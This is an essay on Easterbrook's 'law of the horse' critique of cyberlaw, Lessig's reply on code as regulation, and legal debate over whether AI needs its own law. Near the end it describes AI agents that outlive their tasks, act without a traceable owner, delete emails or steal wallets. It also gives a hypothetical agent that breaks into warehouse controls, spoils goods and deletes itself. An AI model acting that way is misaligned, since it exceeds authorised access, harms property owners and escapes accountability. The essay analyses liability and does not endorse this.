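# Easterbrook's "law of the horse" and whether AI needs its own legal field

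## What Easterbrook argued in 1996

"The law of the horse" is a label for a body of law organized around a thing, such as horses or computers, rather than a legal principle, such as negligence or ownership. Frank Easterbrook, a United States federal appeals judge, made the phrase famous in 1996 when he used it to criticize cyberlaw, then the name for the study of law as it applies to the internet. He argued that a lawyer with an internet problem should turn to the general rules of tort (liability for injuries and other wrongs), contract, property and copyright, which apply whatever the technology. Lawyers have since applied the argument to artificial intelligence, and they disagree about whether the general rules are enough or AI needs its own scholars, courses and statutes.

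Easterbrook spoke at a University of Chicago symposium on the law of cyberspace, whose organisers had asked him to talk about property. The University of Chicago Legal Forum published the talk the same year as *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), alongside articles on encryption keys, anonymity, privacy and copyright. Lawrence Lessig, then a colleague of Easterbrook's, who later wrote the best-known reply, recalled in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) a room packed with cyberlaw devotees whom the judge had, in effect, told to go home.

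Easterbrook came to the subject from law and economics. The Federal Judicial Center's biographical entry *Easterbrook, Frank Hoover* lists a post on the Chicago law faculty from 1978 to 1985 and work for the economic consultancy Lexecon during the same period. Ronald Reagan appointed him to the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in 1985. His background in economics matters because, after a couple of pages on the law of the horse, the essay is mostly about how to make markets in information work.

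### Three meanings of one phrase

Easterbrook took the joke from Gerhard Casper, dean of the University of Chicago Law School from 1979 to 1987, who was proud that the school had no course in the law of the horse. Casper thought a school should offer a "Law and" course only if the second subject could illuminate the entire law. Law and economics met that test, and Chicago could staff it with people of the standing of Ronald Coase, who had won the Nobel Prize in economics. Easterbrook observed that nobody at the symposium was about to win a prize for computer science. He argued that lawyers who dabbled in computing, including himself, risked combining two fields they barely knew and getting the worst of both.

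Easterbrook also used the phrase to make a claim about how people learn law. Many cases deal with horse sales, people kicked by horses, racing licences, veterinary care or prizes at shows. Easterbrook argued that a course collecting all of these would be shallow, because tort law decides the kicking cases, and a student who had read every one of them would still not understand torts. He thought even someone planning a career in the horse trade would do better to study property, torts and commercial transactions, with horse cases mixed in among cases on cucumbers, cats and coal. Looking back on the talk, the legal scholar Andrew Murray grouped cyberlaw with railroad law, aviation law and space law, subjects defined by a technology that have vanished or survive only in niches. The symposium issue lends the claim some support, because its student comments all apply old doctrines to a new network.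 They cover libel, fraud, personal jurisdiction (a court's power over a distant defendant), non-compete agreements and union organising.

Late in the essay, Easterbrook referred to Karl Llewellyn, the commercial lawyer who was chief drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the model statute on business transactions that American states have enacted. Llewellyn used "the law of the horse" to mean rules suited to one-off deals between amateurs, as opposed to rules for trade between merchants. Papke (1999), in *How the Cheyenne Indians Wrote Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code*, quotes Llewellyn's call in 1939 to "unhorse the law of wares" and to admit openly that different kinds of sale need different rules. Llewellyn was criticizing the Uniform Sales Act of 1906. Gilmore (1948), in *On the Difficulties of Codifying Commercial Law*, described how badly that act fitted the commerce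 of its day. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, it presumed payment in cash on delivery at the seller's place of business, and it did not distinguish between an informed merchant and an uninformed customer. Llewellyn's code let merchants choose among several terms, one of which applied by default if they chose none.

This last meaning fits poorly with the advice to stick to general rules. The Uniform Sales Act was a general rule, and it worked badly because its drafters had one kind of sale in mind and applied the same rules to all of them. Easterbrook could answer that Llewellyn sorted transactions by who was dealing and how, not by what they were selling. But he would then be conceding that general law sometimes needs dividing, and the dispute would be over where to divide it and whether a technology is ever a sensible basis for the division.

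### The argument from ignorance

Easterbrook's case against new law for the internet starts from lawyers' ignorance of computers. He argued that their beliefs about the technology were probably false, and that whatever they got right would be out of date in five years, if not five months. He added that legislatures make mistakes even in calm conditions and face pressure from interest groups, so a statute tailored to current technology would probably be obsolete by the time it mattered.

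Gilmore's history of sales law supports part of this. Gilmore warned that the more detail a drafter puts into a commercial statute, the sooner it becomes outdated, and courts might well have updated sales law themselves if the 1906 act had not displaced their role. But the same history also weakens Easterbrook's argument. The old law of warranty assumed that a buyer could judge quality by looking, about as well as the seller could. That assumption was reasonable for a horse but hopeless for factory goods in sealed containers, and railways and mass production eventually forced changes in the substance of the law. Easterbrook held that cheaper copying was only movement along a cost continuum and required no such change, though perhaps more prosecutors. The history of sales law suggests that enough movement along a continuum can make a rule's assumptions false.

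The essay's main evidence comes from the law on photocopying. US copyright law lets people copy some material without the owner's consent if the copying counts as fair use, a doctrine now central to lawsuits over AI training. To decide whether it does, courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. In 1995 a divided federal appeals court ruled that researchers at Texaco, a for-profit company, could not photocopy journal articles to keep for later. Another court had allowed similar copying in 1973, and the Supreme Court split four to four when it reviewed that decision. Easterbrook thought that trivial differences in the facts could have flipped either result.

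He then described how the uncertainty affected the market. The Copyright Clearance Center, which collects copying fees for publishers, asked for 50 cents a page on some articles. Almost nobody paid, because people could not tell whether they owed anything and mailing 50 cents was a nuisance. Publishers recovered the money in advance by raising library subscription prices, often above $500 a year and above $2,000 for some scientific and medical journals. A flat fee has merits, since reading an article does not use it up and an extra copy ought to be free. But a journal could not charge by ability to pay, whereas music licensing societies base a radio station's fee on its revenue. The *Journal of Financial Economics* cost $750 whether the subscriber was Goldman Sachs or a law school, so Goldman Sachs paid too little and Chicago's law school cancelled its subscription.

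Easterbrook asked what chance the law had with computers if it had not managed to fit the photocopier, a machine that everyone understood. His diagnosis is persuasive, because all the trouble in the photocopier story comes from the vagueness of fair use and the cost of collecting small sums, and an internet statute would have fixed neither. His plan to "develop a sound law of intellectual property, then apply it to computer networks" is weaker. The general question was still open after photocopiers had been in offices for decades, and courts facing internet cases could not wait for it to be settled.

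### Clear rights and cheap bargains

The second half of Easterbrook's essay sets out a programme, though people tend to remember the essay as a plea to do nothing. He did write that the right response was "by and large, nothing", followed by carrying on as before. The programme is based on an idea of Coase's. If the law clearly defines who holds a right, and bargaining costs little, the right will end up with whoever values it most, because that person can buy it from anyone who holds it first. Lawmakers therefore don't need to know the best use of a resource, as long as they make the right clear and keep the cost of bargaining low.

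The first item in Easterbrook's programme is clearer rules. A federal working group had proposed in 1995 that copyright owners should control the electronic transmission of their works, and critics thought this gave them too much. Easterbrook supported the proposal because a mistake in that direction is easy to reverse. If free circulation turns out to be best for everyone, an author who holds the right can give permission to the world. But if the statute has abolished the right and a fee would have been best, the author would need a separate contract with every person who might pass the work on, and will never get them. Easterbrook's advice was that when lawmakers are likely to be wrong, they should choose the starting point that private parties can most easily undo. The argument is neat, but it assumes that authors can be found and that asking them is easy, which the photocopier story gives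 some reason to doubt.

Easterbrook next argued that the law should create property rights where none exist. His example was internet domain names, which registrars gave to whoever asked first. In 1996 the addresses clinton96.org and dole96.org led to satires of the candidates. Trademark law does not let people claim names this way, because a firm must use a mark and keep using it to retain it. Easterbrook proposed selling domain names at auction, as the government had begun to do with broadcast frequencies, and letting buyers resell them.

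Easterbrook turned last to institutions for bargaining. Each file could carry instructions on whether a user might view it, copy it once or copy it freely, and at what price. A standards body might define twenty such sets of terms. Browsers and servers would read them, negotiate automatically and send the payment, much as modems already negotiated a speed before exchanging data. The terms would serve as a machine-readable version of Llewellyn's menu for merchants. Easterbrook wrote that computers had also made transactions cheaper, which commentators worried about cheap copying had overlooked.

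Some of this is hard to reconcile with the essay's opening pages. A property right in domain names is a rule for one technology. The point about transaction costs is the kind of thing a lawyer learns by studying computer networks, and it bears on property law well beyond them.

### The programme in court

Easterbrook soon had a chance to apply these ideas as a judge. That June, he wrote the Seventh Circuit's opinion in *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a case about a database compiled from more than 3,000 telephone directories at a cost of over $10 million. ProCD sold it on disc to the public for about $150 and charged businesses more. A licence inside the box limited the cheap version to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that version and resold the listings on the web. The trial court ruled in his favour, reasoning that a buyer cannot agree to terms hidden in a box,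 and that federal copyright law would bar such a licence anyway.

The appeals court reversed on both grounds without relying on any special law of software. It treated the licence as an ordinary contract under the common law and the UCC. The court noted that people often pay first and see the detailed terms later, as when they buy insurance, airline tickets, or a radio with the warranty leaflet packed inside. Zeidenberg could have returned the discs after reading the licence, but he used them instead. Copyright law did not prevent enforcement of the licence, because a copyright binds the whole world while a contract generally binds only the people who made it. The opinion also reused the essay's argument that a buyer could no more complain about contract terms than demand a 750-megabyte disk after paying for 500. In the opinion's version, a buyer could no more rewrite the licence than insist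 on 3,100 directories in place of 3,000.

*ProCD* is good evidence that courts can decide a software case under general law, but weaker evidence that general law determines the result. The trial judge had also applied ordinary contract law, and reached the opposite result by likening the sale to a purchase of goods off a shelf. The two courts differed over how software is sold and which older transaction it most resembles.

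### How the predictions fared

Easterbrook made several predictions about the direction of change, though he called his own predictions worthless. The most definite was that China would have to follow the international consensus if it wanted access to the rest of the network. China connected, but built a filtering system at its borders that blocks thousands of foreign sites.

Automatic payment for copying has only partly come about. Online shops for music, films and software enforce terms and collect payment automatically, but only within their own systems. The open web never adopted a common protocol for paying per copy. The widely used machine-readable licences, those of Creative Commons, mostly permit copying without payment.

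Easterbrook was right about the resale of domain names, which became a large market, but wrong about auctions. Ordinary names still go to whoever registers them first, and auctions settle only some contests, such as rival bids to run a new ending like ".web". An arbitration policy for trademark owners and a 1999 federal cybersquatting statute, written for the internet, curbed the grabbing of famous names. Easterbrook had also hoped that a revision of the UCC's sales article, then under way, would supply ready-made terms for software. *The Rise and Fall of Article 2*, an essay on the code's politics, treats a public split between the code's two sponsoring bodies as the likely end of that fourteen-year effort.

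This record supports Easterbrook's warning that lawyers are bad at predicting technology. It also weakens his programme, which relied on a prediction that bargaining over copies would become nearly free.

### Teaching, studying and legislating

In the essay, Easterbrook does not separate three questions that can have different answers: whether law schools should teach a subject, whether scholars should study it as a field, and whether legislatures should write rules for it.

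Easterbrook's argument from ignorance, his photocopier example and his preference for reversible rules all concern legislation. They are weak arguments against studying the internet, since ignorance is normally a reason to study something. A person could accept all of his case against internet statutes and still want professors to work on the subject.

In *Teaching Cyberlaw*, Goldman (2008), who had taught the subject for more than a decade, agreed with Easterbrook that specialist courses draw students away from the basics and that cyberlaw in 1996 was mostly judges applying old doctrines to new facts. Legislatures then passed a large body of internet statutes, some of them at odds with traditional common law, and a lawyer who had followed Easterbrook's advice would not have known them. By 2008, between half and two thirds of American law schools regularly taught cyberlaw, compared with perhaps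 two dozen courses in 1995–96. Goldman teaches cyberlaw and is hardly neutral, but special statutes have to be taught whether or not legislatures had good reasons to pass them.

Easterbrook made two points about whether to study cyberspace law as a separate subject. He said that isolating property in cyberspace from the rest of intellectual property would weaken the analysis. He also applied Casper's test, which admits any subject that illuminates the entire law. He concluded that cyberspace failed the test because the lawyers in the room knew too little about computers, which is a complaint about the lawyers. Three years later, Lessig took up the question of whether the subject itself could pass.

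## Lessig's reply: what cyberspace teaches about all law

In *The Law of the Horse* (*Harvard Law Review*, 1999), Lessig agreed with Easterbrook that law schools should offer courses that "illuminate the entire law", but argued that a course on cyberspace could do this. He did not defend a course that merely collected torts, contracts and property in cyberspace ("I am not defending the law of the horse"). He claimed that people who study how law and the internet act on each other learn something about the limits of law everywhere, and about ways round those limits. He thought other specialized subjects would not teach the same thing.

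Lessig therefore had to show that the lesson holds outside the internet, and that lawyers would have trouble learning it without studying the internet. The first point turned out to be easier to show.

### Four constraints on behaviour

Lawyers tend to think of law as what Lessig called "an order backed by a threat", such as a speed limit with a fine attached. In the April 1999 draft of *The Law of the Horse*, he described three other constraints on behaviour. Social norms constrain people because neighbours and colleagues punish those who break them. Markets constrain people through prices. The third constraint is architecture, by which he meant the physical world as people find it or build it. A wall stops a snoop, and a highway between two neighbourhoods keeps their residents apart. On the internet the architecture is code, the design of the hardware and software. A programmer decides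 whether a visitor needs a password, whether a purchase leaves a trace and whether two people can exchange encrypted messages.

The constraints work at different times. A driver can break the speed limit and risk a fine, and a rude guest can offend first and lose friends later. A brick wall stops people before they get through, and code works the same way, since a user without the password cannot get in.

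Lessig uses smoking to show how the four interact. A government that wants people to smoke less can use law directly, by banning smoking. It can also tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements that make smoking less respectable, or order manufacturers to reduce the nicotine. These measures also use law, but they affect smokers indirectly, through higher prices, other people's disapproval or less addictive cigarettes. Officials choose among the methods by asking what each would cost and achieve, and what values the choice involves. Lessig expected that regulating code, or the companies that write it, would usually be the most effective method on the internet.

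### The shop counter and the web page

Lessig's main example is children's access to pornography. American states forbid shops to sell it to minors, and the rule works fairly well because a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child. Lessig noted that a child might put on a false moustache or walk on stilts, but such a disguise takes effort and is rarely convincing. A website in the 1990s received only page requests, and a child's request looked the same as an adult's, so the same rule failed online.

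This is a better reply to Easterbrook than a list of new internet problems would have been. A student who followed his advice would learn the general rule about selling to minors, but probably not that it depended on shopkeepers seeing their customers. The internet exposed this dependence because online sellers could not see who was buying.

Congress had tried to restore the rule by threatening to punish websites. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down part of Congress's first statute, largely because most sites had no affordable way to check ages and would have had to withhold the restricted material from adults too. A federal court blocked a second statute early in 1999. Lessig thought the first statute covered too much speech and the second wrongly put the burden on adults.

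The draft describes a hypothetical statute that would have worked through code instead. Browser makers would have to offer a "kids-mode" that parents could switch on and protect with a password. A browser in this mode would signal to every site it visited that the user was a minor, and would send nothing else about the user. The site would then have to withhold material harmful to minors, and could not collect personal data beyond what it needed to answer the request. Adults would not have to do anything. To enforce the rule, investigators could run a program that browsed in kids-mode and reported any suspicious site that let it in. A person would then decide whether to prosecute.

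Lessig thought such a law would be constitutional and easy to comply with, partly because two companies then made about 90 per cent of browsers, and a legislature could identify them and give them orders. He acknowledged that open code limits the state's power to regulate in this way, and he developed that argument in *The Limits in Open Code* (Lessig, 1999). If anyone may read and alter a program's source code, users can remove whatever the government has required. Much browser software is now open, but most people use whatever version a large company ships, so legislatures can still regulate browsers through those companies.

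### Locks that remove fair use

Code can also change the effect of a law that the legislature meant to keep. Lessig's example is copyright, and it involves the same kind of machinery that Easterbrook had recommended for bargaining over files. Mark Stefik, a researcher at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, had proposed "trusted systems", which would let a publisher sell each use of a work separately. A reader might pay to read a book once, or a hundred times, or to copy a passage. The publisher of a printed book cannot sell uses this way, because enforcing the terms would require policing every reader at home. Trusted systems would enforce the terms through software, and would pass a work only to other machines that apply the same controls.

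Lessig worried that such machinery would close the gaps that legislators had deliberately left in copyright. Copyright expires, and until it does, fair use lets people quote and parody a work without permission. But fair use is a defence that the copier raises after the owner sues, and the judge may then dismiss the claim. An owner who has locked the file has no need to sue, so the copier never gets to raise the defence, and readers cannot copy even the passages that the statute allows them to quote.

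Lessig, who taught contract law, made the same objection to people who called such restrictions contracts. Before a court enforces a contract, it decides whether it should, and it may refuse because of a mistake, an excessive penalty or public policy. A program applies its terms without that step. In *ProCD*, Zeidenberg lost only after two courts had considered whether the licence bound him. If the disc had blocked commercial use of its listings, he would have had no hearing unless he brought a case himself.

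Easterbrook can reasonably answer that fair use is justified partly because asking permission costs more than the copy is worth, as it did for the researchers at their photocopiers. If asking costs a penny and takes no time, that justification disappears. But this answer fails for a parodist or a hostile reviewer, because the owner may refuse permission at any price.

Congress had already prohibited breaking digital locks in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, and critics pointed out that the ban could apply to a person who broke one only to make a fair use. Lessig thought Congress could easily have written a narrower law that treated lock-breaking as an aggravating factor when someone had also infringed copyright. The act does provide a small version of the legal response he wanted by letting the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions every three years. Film teachers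 and people repairing their own devices have obtained some.

### Hidden regulation and overbroad regulation

In the published article, Lessig drew three general lessons from cases like these. One is that the features of a technology limit what a government can do, much as a constitution does. The other two, which he called transparency and narrow tailoring, are about what governments do within those limits.

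Lessig's worry about transparency is that a government can regulate through design and escape the blame. The draft gives the example of *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules that stopped doctors at federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion as a method of family planning. A sign giving the administration's opinion would have had little effect, because patients would have discounted it as politics, but many would take a doctor's silence for medical judgment. Lessig expected software to offer many more opportunities for this kind of hidden regulation, because users rarely think of its limits as somebody's decision. America Online, then a leading internet service, limited chat rooms to 23 people. It could as easily have allowed 230, but a user who met the limit was likely to assume that the technology required it.

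Narrow tailoring means choosing a design that solves the problem without making other controls possible. Kids-mode reveals only that a user is a child. Congress could also have pushed every adult to carry a digital certificate stating age, name, sex and citizenship. That would have kept children off the same sites, but governments could then have used the certificates to control access to almost anything else, such as by nationality.

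Legislatures have since tried both approaches. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify that their visitors are adults, which puts the burden where Lessig did not want it. California passed a law closer to kids-mode the same year. It requires operating systems to ask for a user's age at account setup and to give apps the user's age bracket.

### What the two men disagree about

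Lessig was willing to use markets. His proposal for online privacy applied Easterbrook's programme of clear rights and easy bargaining to a subject Easterbrook had not discussed. Shoppers on the web could not see who was tracking them, and companies took their data without paying. Lessig suggested that the state give people a property right in data about themselves. Their browsers would then negotiate with each site under P3P, a protocol that the World Wide Web Consortium was developing for the purpose.

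Easterbrook and Lessig disagree about what happens after the bargaining starts. Easterbrook was content to let private parties settle the rest, but Lessig thought the market would fail to protect some values. For example, a company that sells copy-protected books has little reason to build in an exception for parodists. The draft concludes that no invisible hand will push the people who write code towards the values of a liberal society, and that voters and legislators must sometimes step in.

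David Post, a law professor at Temple University who had long argued that online communities could make their own rules, objected to this part of Lessig's thinking. *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000) reviewed the book-length version of the argument, *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, and read it as an indictment of the invisible hand. Someone who trusts markets can argue that users who dislike one service's design may move to another, whereas a design required by law applies to everybody. The strength of that argument depends on how many services there are and how well users understand the differences between them.

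Lessig's examples have held up unevenly. He was largely right about privacy. Few sites had a reason to honour P3P, and stronger protection came mostly from legislation. Spam is a better example for Easterbrook. Lessig described a dispute in late 1998 that began when the operators of a private blacklist decided that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran its mail servers too loosely. Hewlett-Packard, which used the blacklist, began rejecting the university's email, and the university planned to reject Hewlett-Packard's in return. The dispute ended only when the blacklist's internet provider cut it off. Lessig concluded that a law would work better, perhaps one that required senders to label spam. Congress passed an anti-spam statute in 2003, but the filters that email companies built have probably done more to keep inboxes usable.

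### A difference of degree

Easterbrook's best answer is that governments regulated through design long before the internet. Lessig supplied the examples himself. Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road system, was said to have made the bridges on the way to the Long Island beaches too low for buses, in order to keep out Black residents who had no cars. Scholars have since disputed the story, but nobody doubts that planners can do such things. A speed bump also regulates by design, but openly, since drivers know it was put there on purpose. *Rust* concerns family planning clinics, not computers. If it is the clearest example of hidden regulation, a good course in constitutional or administrative law could teach the lesson.

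Lessig conceded most of this. In the draft he wrote that regulation through architecture was not new and that cyberspace differed from the physical world in degree. But he still argued that cyberspace makes this kind of regulation easier to see. Buildings and roads are hard to change, so people rarely notice that someone chose their design. In the published article he wrote that "the non-plasticity of real-space regulation tends to obscure" the general lessons. Software changes quickly, so lawyers can watch a rule lose its force and regain it within a few years.

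This is a good reason to study the internet, but it is a weaker claim than Lessig's original one, that cyberspace shows lawyers something other areas would not. It also leaves open how long a separate course should last, because lawyers who have learned to look for regulation by design can look for it in any subject.

James Grimmelmann later tried to show that the difference was more than one of degree. In *Regulation by Software* (2005), he credited Lessig with the insight that code regulates, but argued that Lessig was wrong to treat software as a kind of architecture. Software applies rules as a judge does, but automatically, as a wall does. Users cannot ignore the rules and may be unable to find out what they are, and the whole system can fail suddenly. If Grimmelmann is right, studying bridges and speed bumps is a poor substitute for studying software. His list of these features is also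 more useful to legislators than Lessig's general model, because it helps show which problems suit a software solution.

### What became of cyberlaw

Lessig had written against the belief that governments could not control the internet. That belief did not last, and cyberlaw scholars then had to decide what their field was for. In the preface to the second edition of *Code*, Lessig (2006) described the first edition as written in opposition to its time and noted that hardly anyone still expected the internet to stay unregulated.

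In 2013, Andrew Murray divided cyberlaw scholars into two camps. Regulatory scholars ask who controls online behaviour and by what means, which is Lessig's question. Applied scholars ask how the law of defamation, contract or copyright should deal with online disputes. Lessig's article defends the regulatory camp but does little for applied work, which looks much more like the collection of horse cases that Easterbrook mocked. The best defence of applied cyberlaw is still Goldman's practical argument that lawyers need to know the internet statutes.

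Ira Nathenson, a law professor in Florida, thought that Lessig had answered the wrong question. In *Best Practices for the Law of the Horse* (2012), he argued that Easterbrook's challenge was mainly about teaching, and that a theory of regulation does not show what students gain from a course. He proposed having students act as lawyers in simulated disputes on the live internet, so that they practised doctrine, legal skills and professional judgment together. His reading of Easterbrook is fair, since Casper's boast was about a list of courses. But his remedy depends more on the simulations than on the subject, and a teacher of torts or commercial law could also use it.

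Lessig's four constraints have been taken up more widely than his defence of the field. H2O's *Case Studies in Public & Private Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, an open online casebook, assigns six pages of the article to introduce students to code, norms, markets and law. Ryan Calo and Jack Balkin also returned to the cyberlaw debate when they disagreed about what is new about robots and AI.

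## Is AI different enough? The argument among legal scholars

*Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) extended the exchange between Easterbrook and Lessig to robots and artificial intelligence. Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought robots justified legal exceptionalism, meaning that they differ enough from earlier technologies to need systematic changes in law or legal institutions. He also thought lawyers should study robots as a subject separate even from cyberlaw.

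### Calo's test

Calo wanted a test that was neither too easy nor too hard to pass. A test that counted special statutes would be too easy, since dozens of American states already had laws about some kind of robot. The most demanding test came from early internet scholars, who held that no existing legal system could govern cyberspace and that the internet would be a source of its own rules, as the sea is. Few lawyers object to maritime law as a separate field, or would rather teach a unit on the sea in every course on tort, property and contract. Some maritime rules would be unusual on land. For example, a ship's master must make reasonable efforts to rescue a sailor who falls overboard, while tort law seldom requires a bystander to rescue anyone.

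Maritime law weighs against Easterbrook's argument, because it is a body of law about ships that has lasted for centuries. But Calo did not claim that robots need anything so distinct. Under his test, a technology is exceptional if its mainstream use requires a systematic change to law or legal institutions to preserve or, if necessary, replace an existing balance of values. Railways arguably pass, because railway accidents helped make negligence the usual measure of liability. Negligence, which is older than the railway, is the rule that people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Radio passes because it led Congress to create the Federal Radio Commission, the predecessor of today's communications regulator.

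The railway example shows that the test does little to settle whether a technology needs its own legal field. Railways changed tort law, but the new rule applied to everyone, and Easterbrook could teach it in a torts course without mentioning trains. Calo therefore needed a further argument for a separate field. He argued that when a technology upsets the same assumption in several areas of law, scholars should study those areas together. Criminal lawyers deciding how to handle a victim without a perpetrator could then help tort lawyers with an injury that nobody foresaw.

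Calo identified three qualities that set robots apart from the internet:

- Embodiment means that software can now hurt people physically, where its mistakes used to cost them mostly data or money.
- Emergence means that a system does useful or harmful things its makers did not anticipate. Calo's examples include a book that online sellers' programs, reacting to each other, priced in the millions of dollars.
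- Social valence means that people respond to robots as if they were alive. One soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. Tort law does not compensate people for injuries they suffer while rescuing their possessions, and Calo wondered whether that rule would still be fair once such attachments became predictable.

He derived several possible changes from these. Tort law might rely less on whether a defendant could foresee the harm and more on managing risk, as environmental and financial regulation do. Criminal law might add a minor offence for releasing a machine that then does harm. A federal robotics commission could advise other agencies, which lacked the expertise. For example, the Department of Transportation had to borrow engineers from NASA when drivers alleged that faulty software made Toyota cars accelerate.

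Calo also answered Easterbrook's complaint that lawyers do not understand computers. He noted that several leading cyberlaw scholars had trained in computer science, and that We Robot, an annual conference on robotics law, drew nearly as many roboticists as lawyers. This answers the complaint about the people at the 1996 conference, but it is a weaker response to the claim that legislators will misjudge a new technology, because few legislators attend such conferences.

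### Balkin's reply

In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015), a constitutional lawyer at Yale, praised Calo's account but rejected the idea that a technology has essential qualities. He argued that people keep finding new uses for their tools, and that the features lawyers notice depend on those uses and on existing law. Thirty years earlier, people might have said that the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. In 1991 the internet was mostly used to send email and exchange files, and a list of its essential features would have included anonymity, which turned out to be much weaker than it looked.

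Balkin applied the same reasoning to embodiment. Physical injury stood out to lawyers in 2015 partly because courts had limited liability for the purely financial losses that software caused, and Congress had given online services immunity from many claims. A robot that broke someone's arm fell outside those protections. Balkin also declined to draw a sharp line between robots and AI systems without bodies, since an algorithm can also defraud or defame people. The following decade supported his view. Much of the current legal argument is about programs that write text or act over the internet, and embodiment now looks like a feature of the examples people had in mind in 2015.

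Emergence has held up better as an argument. Balkin agreed that it mattered, though only because existing law had no easy answer to it. Lessig had taught that code constrains people much as law does, but Balkin wrote that "Code is lawless", meaning that people may be unable to predict or constrain what a self-learning system does. Someone must then answer for the result, and the candidates include the owner, the operator, the retailer, the hardware designer and the programmers. They can foresee that a new technology will eventually injure someone, but perhaps none of them can foresee how or when. Liability without fault would solve that problem, but Balkin thought it might discourage innovation and would often be wrong for criminal law.

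Balkin's argument supports both sides of the older debate. If the important features of a technology change as people use it, a statute that lists them will soon be out of date, as Easterbrook predicted. But a lawyer who knows only general doctrine will not notice the change, which is a reason to have scholars who watch for it.

### The case for leaving general law alone

Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has applied Easterbrook's argument to free speech. In *Is AI a Horse or a Zebra* (2025), she argues that most worries about AI and speech repeat old debates, and that existing frameworks can and should resolve them. She allows for specialized law when a question is truly novel or when the existing framework stops people from making full use of AI to express themselves.

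The second exception permits special rules that free AI users but not special rules that protect other people from them. The first depends on what counts as novel. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, gives an example that most lawyers would accept, the question of whether AI as such has constitutional rights. Otherwise Sunstein's view is close to Huddleston's. He describes much of free speech law, as applied to AI, as "the law of the horse", meaning established principles in a new setting. A court would still ask, for instance, whether a restriction targets a viewpoint, targets a subject or applies regardless of content.

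Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a broader case in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate. His examples include early elevator statutes. Minnesota required elevator attendants to hold licences, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. Dickinson thinks the ordinary duty of reasonable care would have worked better. Some of the old statutes are easier to defend, though, because they required safety clutches and automatic doors, which protect passengers before an accident, whereas a negligence suit compensates them afterwards.

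Dickinson's best example of old law coping with AI is defamation. Chatbots have falsely accused real people of crimes. Defamation law turns on publication and fault, and has never required the defendant to have composed the words. In 1983, for example, a Georgia court considered a telephone directory that had printed an auto repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Dickinson concludes that an AI company is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the company learns of the falsehood and keeps publishing it.

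Dickinson's objections to special statutes go beyond Easterbrook's point about ignorance. He argues that large companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, that outdated statutes are hard to repeal, and that a rule for one technology treats similar conduct differently. For example, Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, gives no such protection to a printed magazine. He does not oppose all change but says it should be "rare, modest, and general".

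He admits that AI will sometimes cause harm when the victim can't prove that anyone was at fault. A self-driving car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that was never there, and nobody may be able to tell whether the code, the training data or an interaction between systems was the cause. In such cases, he says, courts could leave the loss with the victim, who can buy insurance. They could impose strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault. Or they could use *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a court infer carelessness from the kind of accident, as when a barrel of flour falls from a dealer's window. Another scholar, Mihailis Diamantis, has proposed comparing an AI system's record with the average harm that humans and machines cause when doing the same task.

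Dickinson does not choose among these, although the choice determines whether the victim gets any compensation. Strict liability for defective products was a large change when courts adopted it in the twentieth century. If that change counts as general law adapting, then Dickinson and Calo disagree less than they seem to. Both expect tort law to adjust, and Calo would call the technology exceptional because it forced a broad adjustment. They disagree mainly about who should make the changes. Dickinson trusts judges to make them one case at a time, and he expects industry to capture bodies like a robotics commission.

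### An agent with no operator

All of Dickinson's options except leaving the loss with the victim assume that there is somebody to sue. Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues argue in *Charter of the AI Forest*, a paper posted in December 2026, that there may not be. The abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), describes a gap in liability for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by acting in the world with little supervision. The gap arises when nobody can trace an agent's actions to a principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, because the principal is hidden or doesn't exist.

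This can happen in several ways. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions owners who die while their agents keep running and owners who hide behind anonymous shell companies. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, adds agents that finish a task but are never switched off, and agents that direct other agents through so many layers that no one can connect cause and effect. Weinstock called the incidents so far, such as mass deletion of emails and the theft of a cryptocurrency wallet, relatively limited. Hidden owners are already a familiar problem in computer crime, while agents with no owner at all are still mostly a forecast.

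Suppose an AI agent gets into the controls of a refrigerated warehouse through a password that nobody had changed, and turns off the cooling. Food worth $200,000 spoils. The agent ran on servers that someone had rented under a false name, and it has since deleted itself.

To win in negligence, the warehouse company must name a defendant who owed it a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The claim fails because the company cannot name a defendant. *Res ipsa loquitur* does not help, because that doctrine requires a known defendant who was in charge of what caused the harm. The flour dealer was easy to identify because the barrel fell from his window. If investigators do identify the operator, negligence law works better than its critics suggest. A person who gives an agent a vague goal and open access to the internet can foresee that it may enter systems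 it should not, even if they could not have predicted that it would enter this warehouse's. But a court that requires the exact sequence of events to be foreseeable will find that the harm was not.

Under product liability law, the warehouse could instead sue the company that made the underlying model. It would have to show that the model is a product, that it was defective when the company released it and that the defect caused the loss. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) points out that manufacturers are generally not liable for misuse or later modification that they could not reasonably foresee. That defence matters most for models that anyone may download and alter. As a result, perhaps neither the maker nor the user would have had enough control to be liable. A legislature or court could impose strict liability on the maker anyway, and the warehouse would get its money even though the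 operator had vanished. But if the model was sound and the operator misused it, the maker would be paying for harm the operator caused.

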